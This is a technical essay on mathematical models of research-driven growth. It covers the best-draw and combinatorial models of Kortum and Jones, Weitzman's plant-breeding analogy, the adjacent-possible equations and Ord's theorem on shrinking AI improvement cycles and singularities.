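A simpler model, which is not Kokotajlo's and leaves out most of his program, shows what could have caused these shapes. In this model, civilisation can do every type of task from the start, all projects are equally large, and each completed project redraws the same share of the speeds. The model uses averages instead of random results. After N projects, each type of task has therefore had a number of draws, n, proportional to N.

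Suppose the program draws speeds from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. After n draws, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest one sets a new record with probability 1/n. In an exponential distribution, a new record exceeds the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The expected best speed is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. It reaches 2.9 after ten draws, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand.

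Now suppose the program draws the time a task takes, with a mean of one day. The shortest of n exponential times averages 1/n of a day, so the best time averages a tenth of a day after ten draws and a thousandth after a thousand. Speed then rises roughly in proportion to n instead of its logarithm, because very fast draws are much more common. About one time in ten is less than a tenth of the mean, whereas only one in 22,000 draws is more than ten times the mean when the program draws speeds.

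Kokotajlo's post describes random speeds and exponential distributions, which fits the logarithmic case, but a programmer could just as easily store the time per task. This choice has a large effect on growth, but a user who changed only the on-screen settings would never notice it.

The result for times does not require an exponential distribution. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) applies the same rule to costs, keeping a random change only if it lowers the cost. For a single component whose new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). When the component costs 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.05, only one attempt in twenty succeeds, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last.

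How fast the best time falls depends on how often very small values occur. If the chance of drawing a value below c is proportional to c^γ for small c, the best of n draws falls as n^(−1/γ). Evenly spread and exponentially distributed times both have γ = 1. Squaring the evenly spread random numbers before using them as times gives γ = 0.5, so the best time falls as 1/n². If no task can take less than an hour, the improvement eventually stops.

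### The bonus rule combined with the effort rule

Civilisation completes projects at a rate proportional to its effort multiplied by its speed. Effort can stay fixed or grow in proportion to N, as in a simple version of learning by doing. In the table below, civilisation starts with 10 completed projects and completes one more a year.

| The program draws | Effort | Equation | Growth of N | Years from 10 to 100 projects | Years from 10 to 1,000 projects |
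|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Fixed | dN/dt = k log N | Near-linear | 55 | 395 |
| Times | Fixed | dN/dt = kN | Exponential | 23 | 46 |
| Speeds | Proportional to N | dN/dt = kN log N | Double-exponential | 16 | 25 |
| Times | Proportional to N | dN/dt = kN² | Hyperbolic | 9 | 9.9 |

Only the hyperbolic case has a singularity, after ten years. If effort instead follows the average speed of technology, the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the speed. Growth is then still near-linear when the program draws speeds, and again hyperbolic when it draws times.

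None of the fixed-effort rows reaches a singularity, so they do not explain Kokotajlo's most surprising impression. A change in the distribution could explain it, because with the squared random numbers, speed rises as N² and fixed effort is enough for hyperbolic growth. This supports his suspicion that the results depend on choices hidden in the code.

Percentage gains would have an even stronger effect. A commenter on the post said that much of ordinary research consists of small changes of this kind, such as a process that needs 10% less of some input. If every completed project made all work 10% faster, fixed effort would be enough for a singularity, as it is for the laboratory whose bonuses outpace rising difficulty. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes for a later simulation, uses this type of bonus: each finished experiment multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by some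 factor. Redrawing speeds at random gives weaker feedback, because most draws fail to beat a good record.

Research on real technologies suggests that even the 1/n rule may overstate the speed of progress. McNerney and colleagues also consider designs in which changing one component alters the costs of d components, and they keep a change only if the total cost of those components falls. The cost then falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure for real technologies. In Kokotajlo's program, each task's speed improves separately, so d is 1 and each doubling would halve the time a task takes. If speed grew only as the cube root of N, fixed effort would give p = 1/3, well below exponential growth, and effort proportional to N would give p = 4/3. The comparison is loose because the real figures relate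 cost to the number of units a factory has produced, not to completed research projects.

### Rising difficulty

So far all projects have been equally large. If the number of tasks in a project rises as N^δ, the rate of progress falls by the same factor and the growth exponent falls by δ. When the program draws times, the exponent becomes 1 − δ with fixed effort and 2 − δ with effort proportional to N. At δ = 0.5 the exponents are 0.5 and 1.5, so growth with fixed effort becomes slower than exponential, while growth with rising effort still ends in a singularity. At δ = 1 the exponents are 0 and 1, giving linear and exponential growth, respectively.

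The double-exponential case is more fragile, because any positive δ eventually makes growth slower than exponential. With effort proportional to N and speeds as the random quantity, dN/dt is proportional to N^(1−δ) log N. But at δ = 0.1, the percentage growth rate rises until civilisation has completed about 22,000 projects, so a run that stopped at 10,000 would look superexponential throughout.

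In Kokotajlo's display, the number of tasks grows exponentially with distance from the corner, which suggests a steeper rise in difficulty. If civilisation completes 1,000 projects in order of size, spread evenly along that scale from one task to 1,000, each project is about 0.7% larger than the last. With fixed effort and speed rising in proportion to N, the pace increases until about the 145th project, when it is 53 times the starting pace. After that, project size grows faster than speed, so the pace falls, and the last project takes as long as the first. The first 145 projects together take about seven times as long as the first project alone, and the remaining 855 take about 176 times as long as the first.

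This is the kind of S-shaped curve that Kokotajlo had not found. It appears here because the stock of projects is fixed and all of them are available from the start. In his program, new directions keep adding projects, including easy ones, which postpones the slowdown.

### How new directions speed up progress

Suppose that every project needs 5 out of 100 types of task, and that civilisation can do 50 of the 100. The chance that it can do the first type on a project's list is 50/100. For the next type it is 49/99, then 48/98, 47/97 and 46/96. Multiplying these fractions shows that about 2.8% of projects are feasible. If civilisation can do 80 types, the share is 32%, so a 60% increase in types makes about eleven times as many projects feasible. Raising the fraction of types that civilisation can do to the fifth power gives nearly the same answers, 3% and 33%.

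The projects do not have to be random for this to hold. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, use an exact law for technologies made of distinct components. Averaged over every possible choice of n components, the number of technologies with c components that you can make is proportional to the number of ways to choose c items from n. The list of technologies can have any structure because the average is over the choice of components.

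Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, show the effect in a collection of 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a random third of the ingredients can make 597 of the recipes on average, or about 1%. It can make about a third of the recipes with one ingredient, a ninth of those with two, and so on. Simple recipes therefore dominate early, and complex ones gain most as the kitchen acquires more ingredients. Recipes with cocoa, which average 7.2 ingredients, are more than three times as likely to be possible in the small kitchen as those with cayenne, which average 10.6. In the full kitchen, however, cayenne appears in more recipes than cocoa.

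Kokotajlo's program opens task types at random, but a research community can choose which to open. In the recipe data, a cook who always picks the ingredient that is most useful now can at first make twice as many dishes as one who plans for a full kitchen, but later the planner can make twice as many. Fink and colleagues find that both do better than a cook who adds ingredients in alphabetical order. The program may therefore understate how quickly new directions open, at least where researchers can judge which skills will combine well.

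Unlocking alone can produce a curve that looks like a singularity. Suppose speeds never change, there is a very large stock of projects, and completed projects open new task types at a constant rate per project. Under "all projects all the time", the pace of completion then rises as the fifth power of the number of open types. If 50 types are open and new ones open at first at a rate of one a year, the 80th opens after 10.6 years and the 100th, which is the last, after 11.7. The curve would reach a singularity at 12.5 years, but it stops accelerating at 11.7 because no types are left to open. Research then continues at a constant 32 times its original pace.

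If bonuses fall on task types at random, more and more of them fall on types that are already open, so the change is more gradual. It takes about 14 years to open 80 types and about 21 to open 99. The pace still rises almost 32-fold before levelling off.

This helps to explain the apparent singularities under fixed effort, because the effort in those runs may not have been fixed. Under "all projects all the time", more projects are under way whenever more are feasible. Even the limit of 100 projects may have no effect at first, because civilisation works on every feasible project until more than 100 are feasible. If the stock contains 1,000 projects of five types each, only about 28 are feasible when 50 types are open, and the number does not reach 100 until about 64 types are open.

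The same numbers may also explain why research stagnated only early on. With 20 types open, the average number of feasible projects in that stock is 0.2, so most runs would never start. With 30 types open, it is about two, and research ends if those two projects open no new type that another project needs. With 80 types open, about 320 projects are feasible, so research is very unlikely to end early through bad luck. A fixed stock must still run out eventually, but that differs from the early stagnation Kokotajlo saw.

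### Growth with some tasks off limits

The unlocking calculation also explains how growth can occur when some tasks never get faster. Suppose 20 of the 100 task types cannot be improved, and each project again needs five types. About 32% of projects need none of the 20, so nothing limits how fast they can become. In the other 68%, at least one task keeps its original speed. If the five types originally took equal time, a project with one such task can become at most five times faster. The number of projects civilisation completes can therefore grow rapidly even though most projects have hit a limit.

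This depends heavily on how many types a project needs. With 20 types per project instead of five, only 0.7% of projects would avoid the off-limits tasks. In Kokotajlo's program, the small projects near the corner of the display need few types, so they are the most likely to avoid those tasks. They are also the quickest to finish, so they weigh heavily in a count of completed projects.

The growth also lasts only while unrestricted projects remain. In a stock of 1,000 projects, about 320 could finish at an accelerating pace, after which the overall pace would depend on the remaining 680. If a cure for some disease were among those 680, it could arrive at most five times faster, however quickly projects as a whole were being finished. The economic models of bottlenecks address this limit directly, by describing how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another.

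### Vertical lines and true singularities

Such a program cannot produce a true singularity, because it has a finite number of projects and does a finite amount of work in each step. If every project takes at least one step, "100 doable projects" allows at most 100 completions per step, so growth would eventually become linear no matter how fast the tasks become.

Steps also delay the explosion in an equation that does have a singularity. The hyperbolic case in the table has one in year 10. If a computer updates N only once a year, adding the current yearly rate each time, N is only 61 in year 10 and 583 in year 13. By then the annual increase is several times larger than N, and N reaches about 264 million in year 16. The last few steps look almost vertical on a logarithmic plot, but every value is finite, and the steep part comes several years after the equation's singularity.

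The integral test depends on how the growth rate behaves as A goes to infinity, and a single run cannot reach that range. Repeated runs with smaller steps and larger stocks of projects could provide indirect evidence. With half-year steps, the hyperbolic example reaches 96 in year 10 instead of 61, and that value rises without limit as the steps shrink further. For exponential or double-exponential growth, the value for any given year approaches a finite limit. The runs would also reveal a burst caused by unlocking, because the pace would level off once all types were open, however many projects remained. Kokotajlo's post reports no comparison of this kind.

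## Models in which ideas are found by search and combination

In Kokotajlo's program, each completed project triggers a random search for better ways of working and opens up types of task that make new projects possible. Other researchers have modelled these two processes separately. In models of search, researchers sample candidate ideas and use the best one found so far. In models of combination, each new idea can be combined with the old ones, so the number of candidates grows explosively. The value of these candidates depends on how good the rare best ones are and on how many can be tested.

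### Search and the upper tail

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while employment in research rose sixfold. In his model, researchers sample production techniques from a probability distribution, and producers use only the best technique found so far. A new technique that beats the current best is a breakthrough and leads to a patent. Breakthroughs therefore become rarer as technology advances.

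How fast the record rises depends on the distribution's upper tail, where the rare, very good ideas are. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw after K draws sets a new record is about 1/K. The record therefore lies near the level that one draw in K exceeds.

| Distribution | Level that 1 draw in 1,000 exceeds | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
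|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential (mean of 1) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto (minimum of 1, β = 2) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a draw above x is x^(−β), so a higher β means a thinner tail. When β = 2, each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the Pareto record by about 32. The same increase adds 6.9 to the exponential record and adds less and less to the normal one.

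If A is the productivity of the best technique, the Pareto tail gives A ≈ K^(1/β). When the number of draws grows at a constant rate, A grows at that rate divided by β. A sixfold rise in research employment over forty years is about 4.5% a year, and with β = 2 a research force that kept growing at this pace would eventually raise productivity by 2.2% a year. If each of L researchers makes one draw a year, then

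dA/dt = (1/β) L A^(1−β)

This is Jones's 1990s equation without duplication, and the tail exponent measures the depletion effect. Kortum's model thus explains why progress gets harder as a power of A.

An exponential tail makes progress get harder much faster. The same reasoning then gives dA/dt proportional to L e^(−cA), so exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress, as in Chollet's account. Kortum therefore needed a Pareto tail to get exponential growth. Jones is slightly uncomfortable with assuming one, because economists usually derive Pareto distributions, such as those of incomes and city sizes, from a growth process.

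Search models can allow the shape of the tail to change. In Chen's *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (2023), firms' productivities follow a Pareto distribution whose tail thickens over time as its exponent falls towards 1. The economy still approaches a steady growth rate.

### Combinatorially many draws

Jones drops the Pareto tail and instead assumes that the number of draws grows much faster. He treats ideas as recipes. A cook who can include or leave out each of N ingredients has 2^N possible recipes, which is about a thousand with 10 ingredients, a million with 20 and a trillion with 40. In the model, researchers add ingredients and learn the productivity of every new recipe they make possible. If N grows exponentially, so does the logarithm of the number of recipes. The best draw from an exponential distribution rises with that logarithm, so productivity grows exponentially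 at the same rate as N.

The result covers many familiar distributions with thin tails, but not all of them:

| Tail, from thin to thick | Best of K draws grows as | K grows exponentially | K = 2^N, and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | log(log K) | Logarithm of time | Linear |
| Normal | √(log K) | Square root of time | Exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | log K | Linear | Exponential, at the rate of N |
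| Lognormal | about e^√(log K) | Slower than exponential | Superexponential |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Exponential | Superexponential |

Demographers use the Gompertz distribution to model human lifespans, and its tail is so thin that even 2^N draws give only linear growth. A lognormal variable has a logarithm that follows a normal distribution. If ideas make percentage improvements that follow a normal distribution, growth accelerates. Jones calls such growth explosive, but no entry in the table has a singularity, because N grows at a fixed rate and A is therefore finite at every date.

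When ideas are found by combining ingredients, exponential growth does not require a Pareto tail, but it still requires a growing number of researchers. In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients researchers add each year depends on how many researchers there are and how many ingredients they already have, with the usual allowance for duplication. The total number of ingredients, N, then grows exponentially only because population does. If a fixed number of researchers added ingredients at a constant pace, N would rise linearly, and with an exponential tail, productivity would too.

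The tail matters even more if better ideas increase the supply of research labour, as when AI systems do the research on a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose the number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and each adds ingredients at a constant pace. A normal tail then gives linear growth, an exponential tail gives exponential growth, and a lognormal tail gives a singularity. These distributions differ most beyond the best ideas found so far, where past research offers little evidence.

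Jones also finds a tail thick enough for a constant research force to sustain exponential growth, as Romer assumed. In this case the logarithm of productivity follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which gives a thicker tail than any in the table. Jones offers this as an illustration of his method rather than a realistic model, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than economists observe.

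### What patent counts can test

The tail is hard to observe, but Kortum's and Jones's models make different predictions about the number of valuable new ideas. With a Pareto tail, a new record beats the old one by a constant percentage on average, so a constant number of records each year is enough for exponential growth. With an exponential tail, each record adds only a constant amount, a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so exponential growth requires an exponentially rising number of records.

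American patent counts at first seemed to support Kortum's model. Inventors in the United States received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. Jones calculates that in the model this rise would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which has not happened.

Patent law also changed around 1980, so a recent patent may represent less than an older one. Jones therefore examines counts of breakthrough patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones. The annual number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the whole century. It grew by 3.9% a year from 1950 to 2002, or 2.0% excluding computers and electronics. But it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum would expect, and most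 of the growth came later.

Jones also reports that patenting increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, and that academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970. On balance, the evidence favours a growing number of small ideas. But it supports a combinatorial search only indirectly, because more researchers could produce more patents and papers in many other ways.

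### The number of recipes to test

In Jones's model, just 300 ingredients allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ recipes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could test them one at a time, yet the model assumes that researchers find the best one.

Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take much time to evaluate. The economist George Akerlof remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and Jones thinks a cook can reject those at once. Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves without searching billions of positions. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking recipes rises only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher needs to study only a constant number of them in depth.

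This reply is less convincing because Jones treats each recipe's productivity as an independent draw. In his model, experience with chicken and with ice cream gives a cook no information about chicken ice cream. A grandmaster can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later research, though he expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly.

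In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties and uses the successful offspring as parents in later crosses. He argues that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process the many potential ideas into usable form.

Suppose the station has 200 varieties, of which ten are new this year, and one cross in a hundred succeeds. The ten new varieties allow 1,945 new crosses, which produce 19 more varieties. If the station tests every new cross, it gets about 40, 95, 291, 1,452 and 19,900 new varieties over the next five years. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than any exponential. But the station would have to test two million crosses in the last of those years and 240 million in the year after.

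Once the possible crosses greatly outnumber the test plots, the number of new varieties depends only on the number of plots. Suppose each test has a fixed cost, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on tests, and output is proportional to the number of useful ideas. New ideas then arrive in proportion to existing ones, and growth eventually becomes exponential, at a rate that depends on the share spent on testing. The number of combinations no longer affects the growth rate, a result that Jones calls "somewhat disappointing and puzzling". If useful ideas made each test cheaper, growth could keep accelerating.

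### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that could arise next from what exists now. The Space Shuttle, for example, could not arise before rocketry. In 2018 Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues turned the idea into an equation for M, the number of different goods or tools in an economy. The number of new items in the next period is found by multiplying the number of combinations of existing items of each size by a weight, then adding the results. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, presumes that larger combinations are harder for people to discover and test, and uses this to justify giving them smaller weights.

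Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study a version that runs in continuous time and includes chance. If the weight on a combination of i items is α^i, with α between 0 and 1, the expected number of additions per unit of time is

(1 + α)^M − 1

At α = 0.01, a pair of items has a weight of one in 10,000, and a triple has a weight of one in a million. The table shows what these weights imply.

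| Items, M | Expected additions per unit of time | Average time left until M becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 242 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.005 |

The curve looks flat for a long time because there are few items to combine. The equation also counts changes to single items, which supply most of the additions at first, so early growth is close to exponential, at 1% per unit of time. Going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of the 242 units. Even at 100 items, changes to single items account for 1.0 of the 1.7 expected additions, pairs for 0.5 and larger combinations for the rest.

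Larger combinations become important later because, as items accumulate, the number of such combinations grows enough to make up for their lower weights. At 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, which contribute about 50 additions per unit of time. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of ten items, each with a weight of only 10⁻²⁰, and together they contribute about 2,600.

If no items are lost, the continuous-time version reaches infinity in finite time whenever combinations of two or more items have any weight. Steel and colleagues prove this by adding up the average waiting times between additions, as the integral test does for smooth growth. With only single items, growth is exponential. With only pairs, the rate of addition rises as the square of M, so growth is hyperbolic. With combinations of every size, the rate rises exponentially with M, as in Yudkowsky's equation. In that case,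 M passes 1,160 only in the last thousandth of a time unit before it becomes infinite.

The original equation advances in whole steps, so M is finite after every step, but it can still grow extremely fast. Starting from 1,000 items with α = 0.01, the first step adds about 21,000 items and the second adds about 10⁹⁵.

Steel and colleagues checked their theory with simulations that combined at most four items at a time. Ten random runs took an average of about 250 time units to reach 5,000 items, close to the theoretical 242 units for reaching infinity. They also tried a version in which items disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived. With each item disappearing at a rate of 1% per unit of time, seven runs out of ten exploded and three lost all their items. With losses, M must eventually explode or fall to zero. The outcome depends mostly on the start, when there are only ten items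 and additions and losses occur at nearly equal rates. Halving the loss rate would reduce the chance of extinction to less than one in a thousand.

Steel and colleagues suggest that the model describes the history of tools, which went from perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago to several hundred in the late Stone Age, thousands in Mesopotamia and billions today. They also point to the sudden upturn in world output per person after about 1850. They claim only a qualitative match and did not fit the model to data. With the settings in the table, the match is poor. If the 242 time units represent 2.6 million years, the model goes from 1,000 tools to infinity in about fifty years, whereas the actual rise from thousands to billions took about 5,000 years. Lower weights on large combinations would make the final rise less abrupt. Steel and colleagues also acknowledge that the upturn in output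 could be explained by a birth rate that rose for outside reasons, such as mass production and international trade.

A finite set of possible items would also prevent the explosion. *Towards a physics of evolution* describes such a system, in which new items make so many others possible that nearly all of them eventually appear.

A less visible assumption is that the weights, which allow for the difficulty of testing a combination, do not fall when more combinations are waiting to be tested. With 100 items there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and each keeps its own chance of producing something, as though it had its own inventor. Jones mentions a growth model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that avoids explosive growth by assuming that extra combinations matter less and less, until a further percentage increase in their number produces no more ideas.

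### More possibilities and slower discovery

With one explorer instead of 10³⁰, discovery can slow down even as the number of possibilities grows. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria et al., 2014) models this with an urn of coloured balls. At each step, someone draws a ball and returns it with ρ more of the same colour, to represent people's tendency to repeat what they know. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn.

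Each discovery removes one colour from the stock of undiscovered colours and adds ν + 1, so the stock keeps growing. But balls of colours already drawn may accumulate faster. If ν is less than ρ, the number of colours discovered after t draws grows as t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, it takes four times as many draws to find twice as many colours. If ν is greater than ρ, a constant fraction of draws eventually produces new colours, and growth is linear. Growth can never be faster than linear, since each draw reveals at most one new colour.

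Tria and colleagues found the slowing pattern in the words of texts, songs people play online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags people attach to web content. These data are only loosely relevant to research, because a song can be new to a listener without being new to the world. In *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), the same researchers describe a walker on a network that grows whenever the walker reaches a point for the first time. There too, the adjacent possible expands while the number of walkers stays the same.

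Feedback from discoveries to effort would produce a singularity in the urn model only if effort, measured in draws per year, rose faster than the number of discoveries. If draws per year rose in proportion to the number of colours already discovered, that number would grow at most exponentially.

New components can still make it possible to find a design that direct search would not. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2006) describes a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random, kept those that met one of a list of needs, and used them as components for later circuits. Some runs produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, which is one of about 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Complicated circuits appeared only after simpler ones had become available as components.

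This supports the idea that discoveries open new directions, but it does not support the explosive rate of testing in the adjacent-possible equation. Each run tests one random combination per step, so the number of new circuits can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Combination makes some of those trials far more valuable than they would otherwise be.

### AI and the choice of what to combine

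AI could increase the number of trials, but firms also choose which ideas to try. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas, such as ones from physics and finance, succeeds less often, but each success adds more to knowledge and opens more opportunities for later research. The successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovation replaces its own.

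In this model, AI performs a given share of research tasks. It makes all combinations of ideas easier, especially combinations of distant ideas. But beyond some level of automation, firms may choose to combine ideas that are more similar, because AI also helps their rivals. Innovations come faster, so each monopoly ends sooner. Successfully combining distant ideas shortens the monopoly further because it gives rivals more new opportunities.

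Expected knowledge growth is the number of innovations per year multiplied by the average proportional gain from each, measured in logarithms. In the baseline simulation, firms choose the most distant combinations when AI performs about 80% of tasks. With more automation, each innovation is smaller, but knowledge growth keeps rising because innovations are more frequent. An alternative simulation assumes larger gains from distance, more opportunities for rivals and less duplication. In that simulation, firms choose the most distant combinations at 25% automation, and knowledge growth rises until about 70% automation and then falls.

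The slowdown comes from firms combining more similar ideas as automation increases, not from a shortage of ideas. Firms would never do this if distant discoveries opened no more opportunities than near ones. Bazzichi and colleagues show that competition leads firms to combine ideas that are more similar than is best for society, at least when each discovery multiplies knowledge by less than about 2.7. With the number of firms and the level of automation fixed, combining slightly more distant ideas would raise growth.

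Such a slowdown appears in the simulations with alternative settings but not in the baseline, so the simulations show only that it is possible, not that it is likely. The model also assumes that wages and the price of AI rise in proportion to knowledge. The cost of each research attempt therefore rises too, and at any fixed level of automation growth stays exponential on average rather than accelerating. More automation can change the growth rate but cannot make growth explosive.

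### When testing is the limit

Whether these models explode depends mainly on whether testing a combination uses a scarce resource. Suppose the plant-breeding station has room for only 10,000 crosses a year. In the first three years, there are about 1,900, 4,000 and 9,500 new crosses, so the station can test them all, and discoveries accelerate. More plots wouldn't help in these years, because the station is short of varieties to cross. In the fourth year, 29,000 new crosses are possible, but the station can test only 10,000. From then on it finds 100 new varieties a year, so growth is linear even though the supply of untested crosses keeps growing.

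After the fourth year, growth depends on how the number of plots changes. If the number of plots rises by 3% a year, the number of varieties eventually rises by 3% a year too. If the number of plots rises in proportion to the number of varieties, growth is exponential without any outside source of growth. A singularity requires a stronger response, such as the number of plots rising as the number of varieties to the power 1.5. Someone who observed only the first three years would learn how fast possibilities multiply, but not how the number of plots responds to the number of varieties.

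Better selection can also relieve the shortage. Bazzichi and colleagues cite models by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which AI ranks candidate molecules, materials or designs before costly tests. If one candidate in 10,000 works, a perfect ranking would make each test 10,000 times as productive. Every test would then succeed, so faster discovery would require more tests or larger gains from each success.

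## Models that count the time each cycle takes

Tests also take time, and nobody can build on a result before it exists. The continuous-time equations leave out this delay. In dA/dt = kA^p, a gain in A instantly raises the speed of progress. Ord argues that the length of the delay largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

If dA/dt = 0.1A² and A starts at 1, A diverges in year 10. If A instead grows by 0.1A² at the end of each year, as in the simulated hyperbola with yearly updates, it stays finite at every date, reaching about 6.1 in year 10 and about 16,000 in year 15. Such steps introduce an approximation error when a computer simulates a smooth process. But if a real research cycle takes a year, the steps describe it better than the smooth equation does, and the singularity is an error that comes from treating growth as continuous.

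The smooth equation is a good guide when cycles are short. If cycles are monthly and each adds a twelfth as much as a yearly cycle, A passes one million about eight months after year 10, rather than six years after. Ord gives the example of a microphone thirty metres from its loudspeaker. The howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice, but a cycle of AI improvement can take months or years.

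Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is easily confused with the doubling time. In the yearly example, A grows 41-fold between years 14 and 15, equivalent to doubling every ten weeks, and a year later it is doubling every five. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so growth keeps accelerating but never reaches a singularity.

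### Cycles that get shorter

The halving cycles that end in year 4 come from Ord's retelling of Solomonoff's loop. The original essay, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), instead uses smooth equations for the size of the computer science community, c, which counts people and machines and starts at 1. The cost of computing halves every four years when c is 1 and every two years when c is 2. Society spends a fixed sum on AI each year, which buys more artificial scientists as computing gets cheaper. For large c, the equations reduce to the power law with p = 2.

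The date of the singularity depends on the budget. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21 and a half. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case. In his equations, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before the singularity, when the cost of computing halves every two weeks. He attributed past improvements to new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits, and it is hard to see how anyone could design, build and install a new kind of chip in two weeks.

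The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose notes from 1999 and 2003 Ord summarises, asked how much faster each generation of machines has to be for the total time to stay finite. Doubling the speed every time is more than enough. Suppose the first cycle takes a year and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, so the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years. The total grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four fractions, the next eight, and so on. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles last 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … years, and the total never exceeds 1.65 years.

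| Length of the nth cycle (years) | Total after 10 cycles | Total after 1,000 cycles | Total after 1 million cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.4 | none |
| 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 1/2^(n−1) | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2 |

The total time is infinite if the nth cycle takes 1/n years, or even 1/(n log n) years, but finite if it takes 1/n^1.01 years. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes superhuman machines that create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Cycles of 1/n years fit that description, but they don't produce a singularity in Ord's mathematical sense.

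### Ord's theorem

Ord combines these observations in a theorem about progress that comes in separate cycles, each with a finite gain. A has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains in A add up to infinity.

A passes every finite level by some definite date if and only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many cycles there are. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish before a definite date, and A passes any given level after finitely many of them.

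A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth cycle takes 1/n² years, adding 1 to A in each cycle is enough to produce a singularity, and so is adding 1/n in the nth cycle. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, no gain per cycle is large enough. Larger gains and shorter cycles both make the curve steeper, but it can become vertical only if the cycles get shorter.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops, which also show that the classification may reveal little about the near future. In the first, the cycles last 1/n years and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after a year, 8 after 18 months, 2,048 after 22 months and a 620-digit number after 25 months. Anyone living through this growth would call it an explosion, but it never has a singularity. In the second loop, the cycles last 1/n^1.01 years and the nth adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 100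 years, yet A gains only about 10 in the first decade. By year 45, A has gained about 60, and each cycle has to finish in roughly the time light takes to cross an atom.

### Minimum cycle times, phases and plateaus

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds and directs the model, in seconds. But better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

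A step that nobody can speed up sets a minimum time for the whole cycle. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science with the example of a project in which 40% of the work becomes 90 times faster. The whole project gets only about 65% faster, so twelve months become just over seven. Removing the accelerated part would save only another two days. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) identifies training that must take place in real time in the physical world as one source of steps that can't be sped up.

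Once cycles stop getting shorter, the type of growth depends on the gain per cycle. Equal additions to A give linear growth, and equal percentage gains give exponential growth. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and derives a sequence of phases from it. Growth is a slow exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as AI systems shorten the cycle, then becomes a fast exponential when the cycle reaches its minimum length. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

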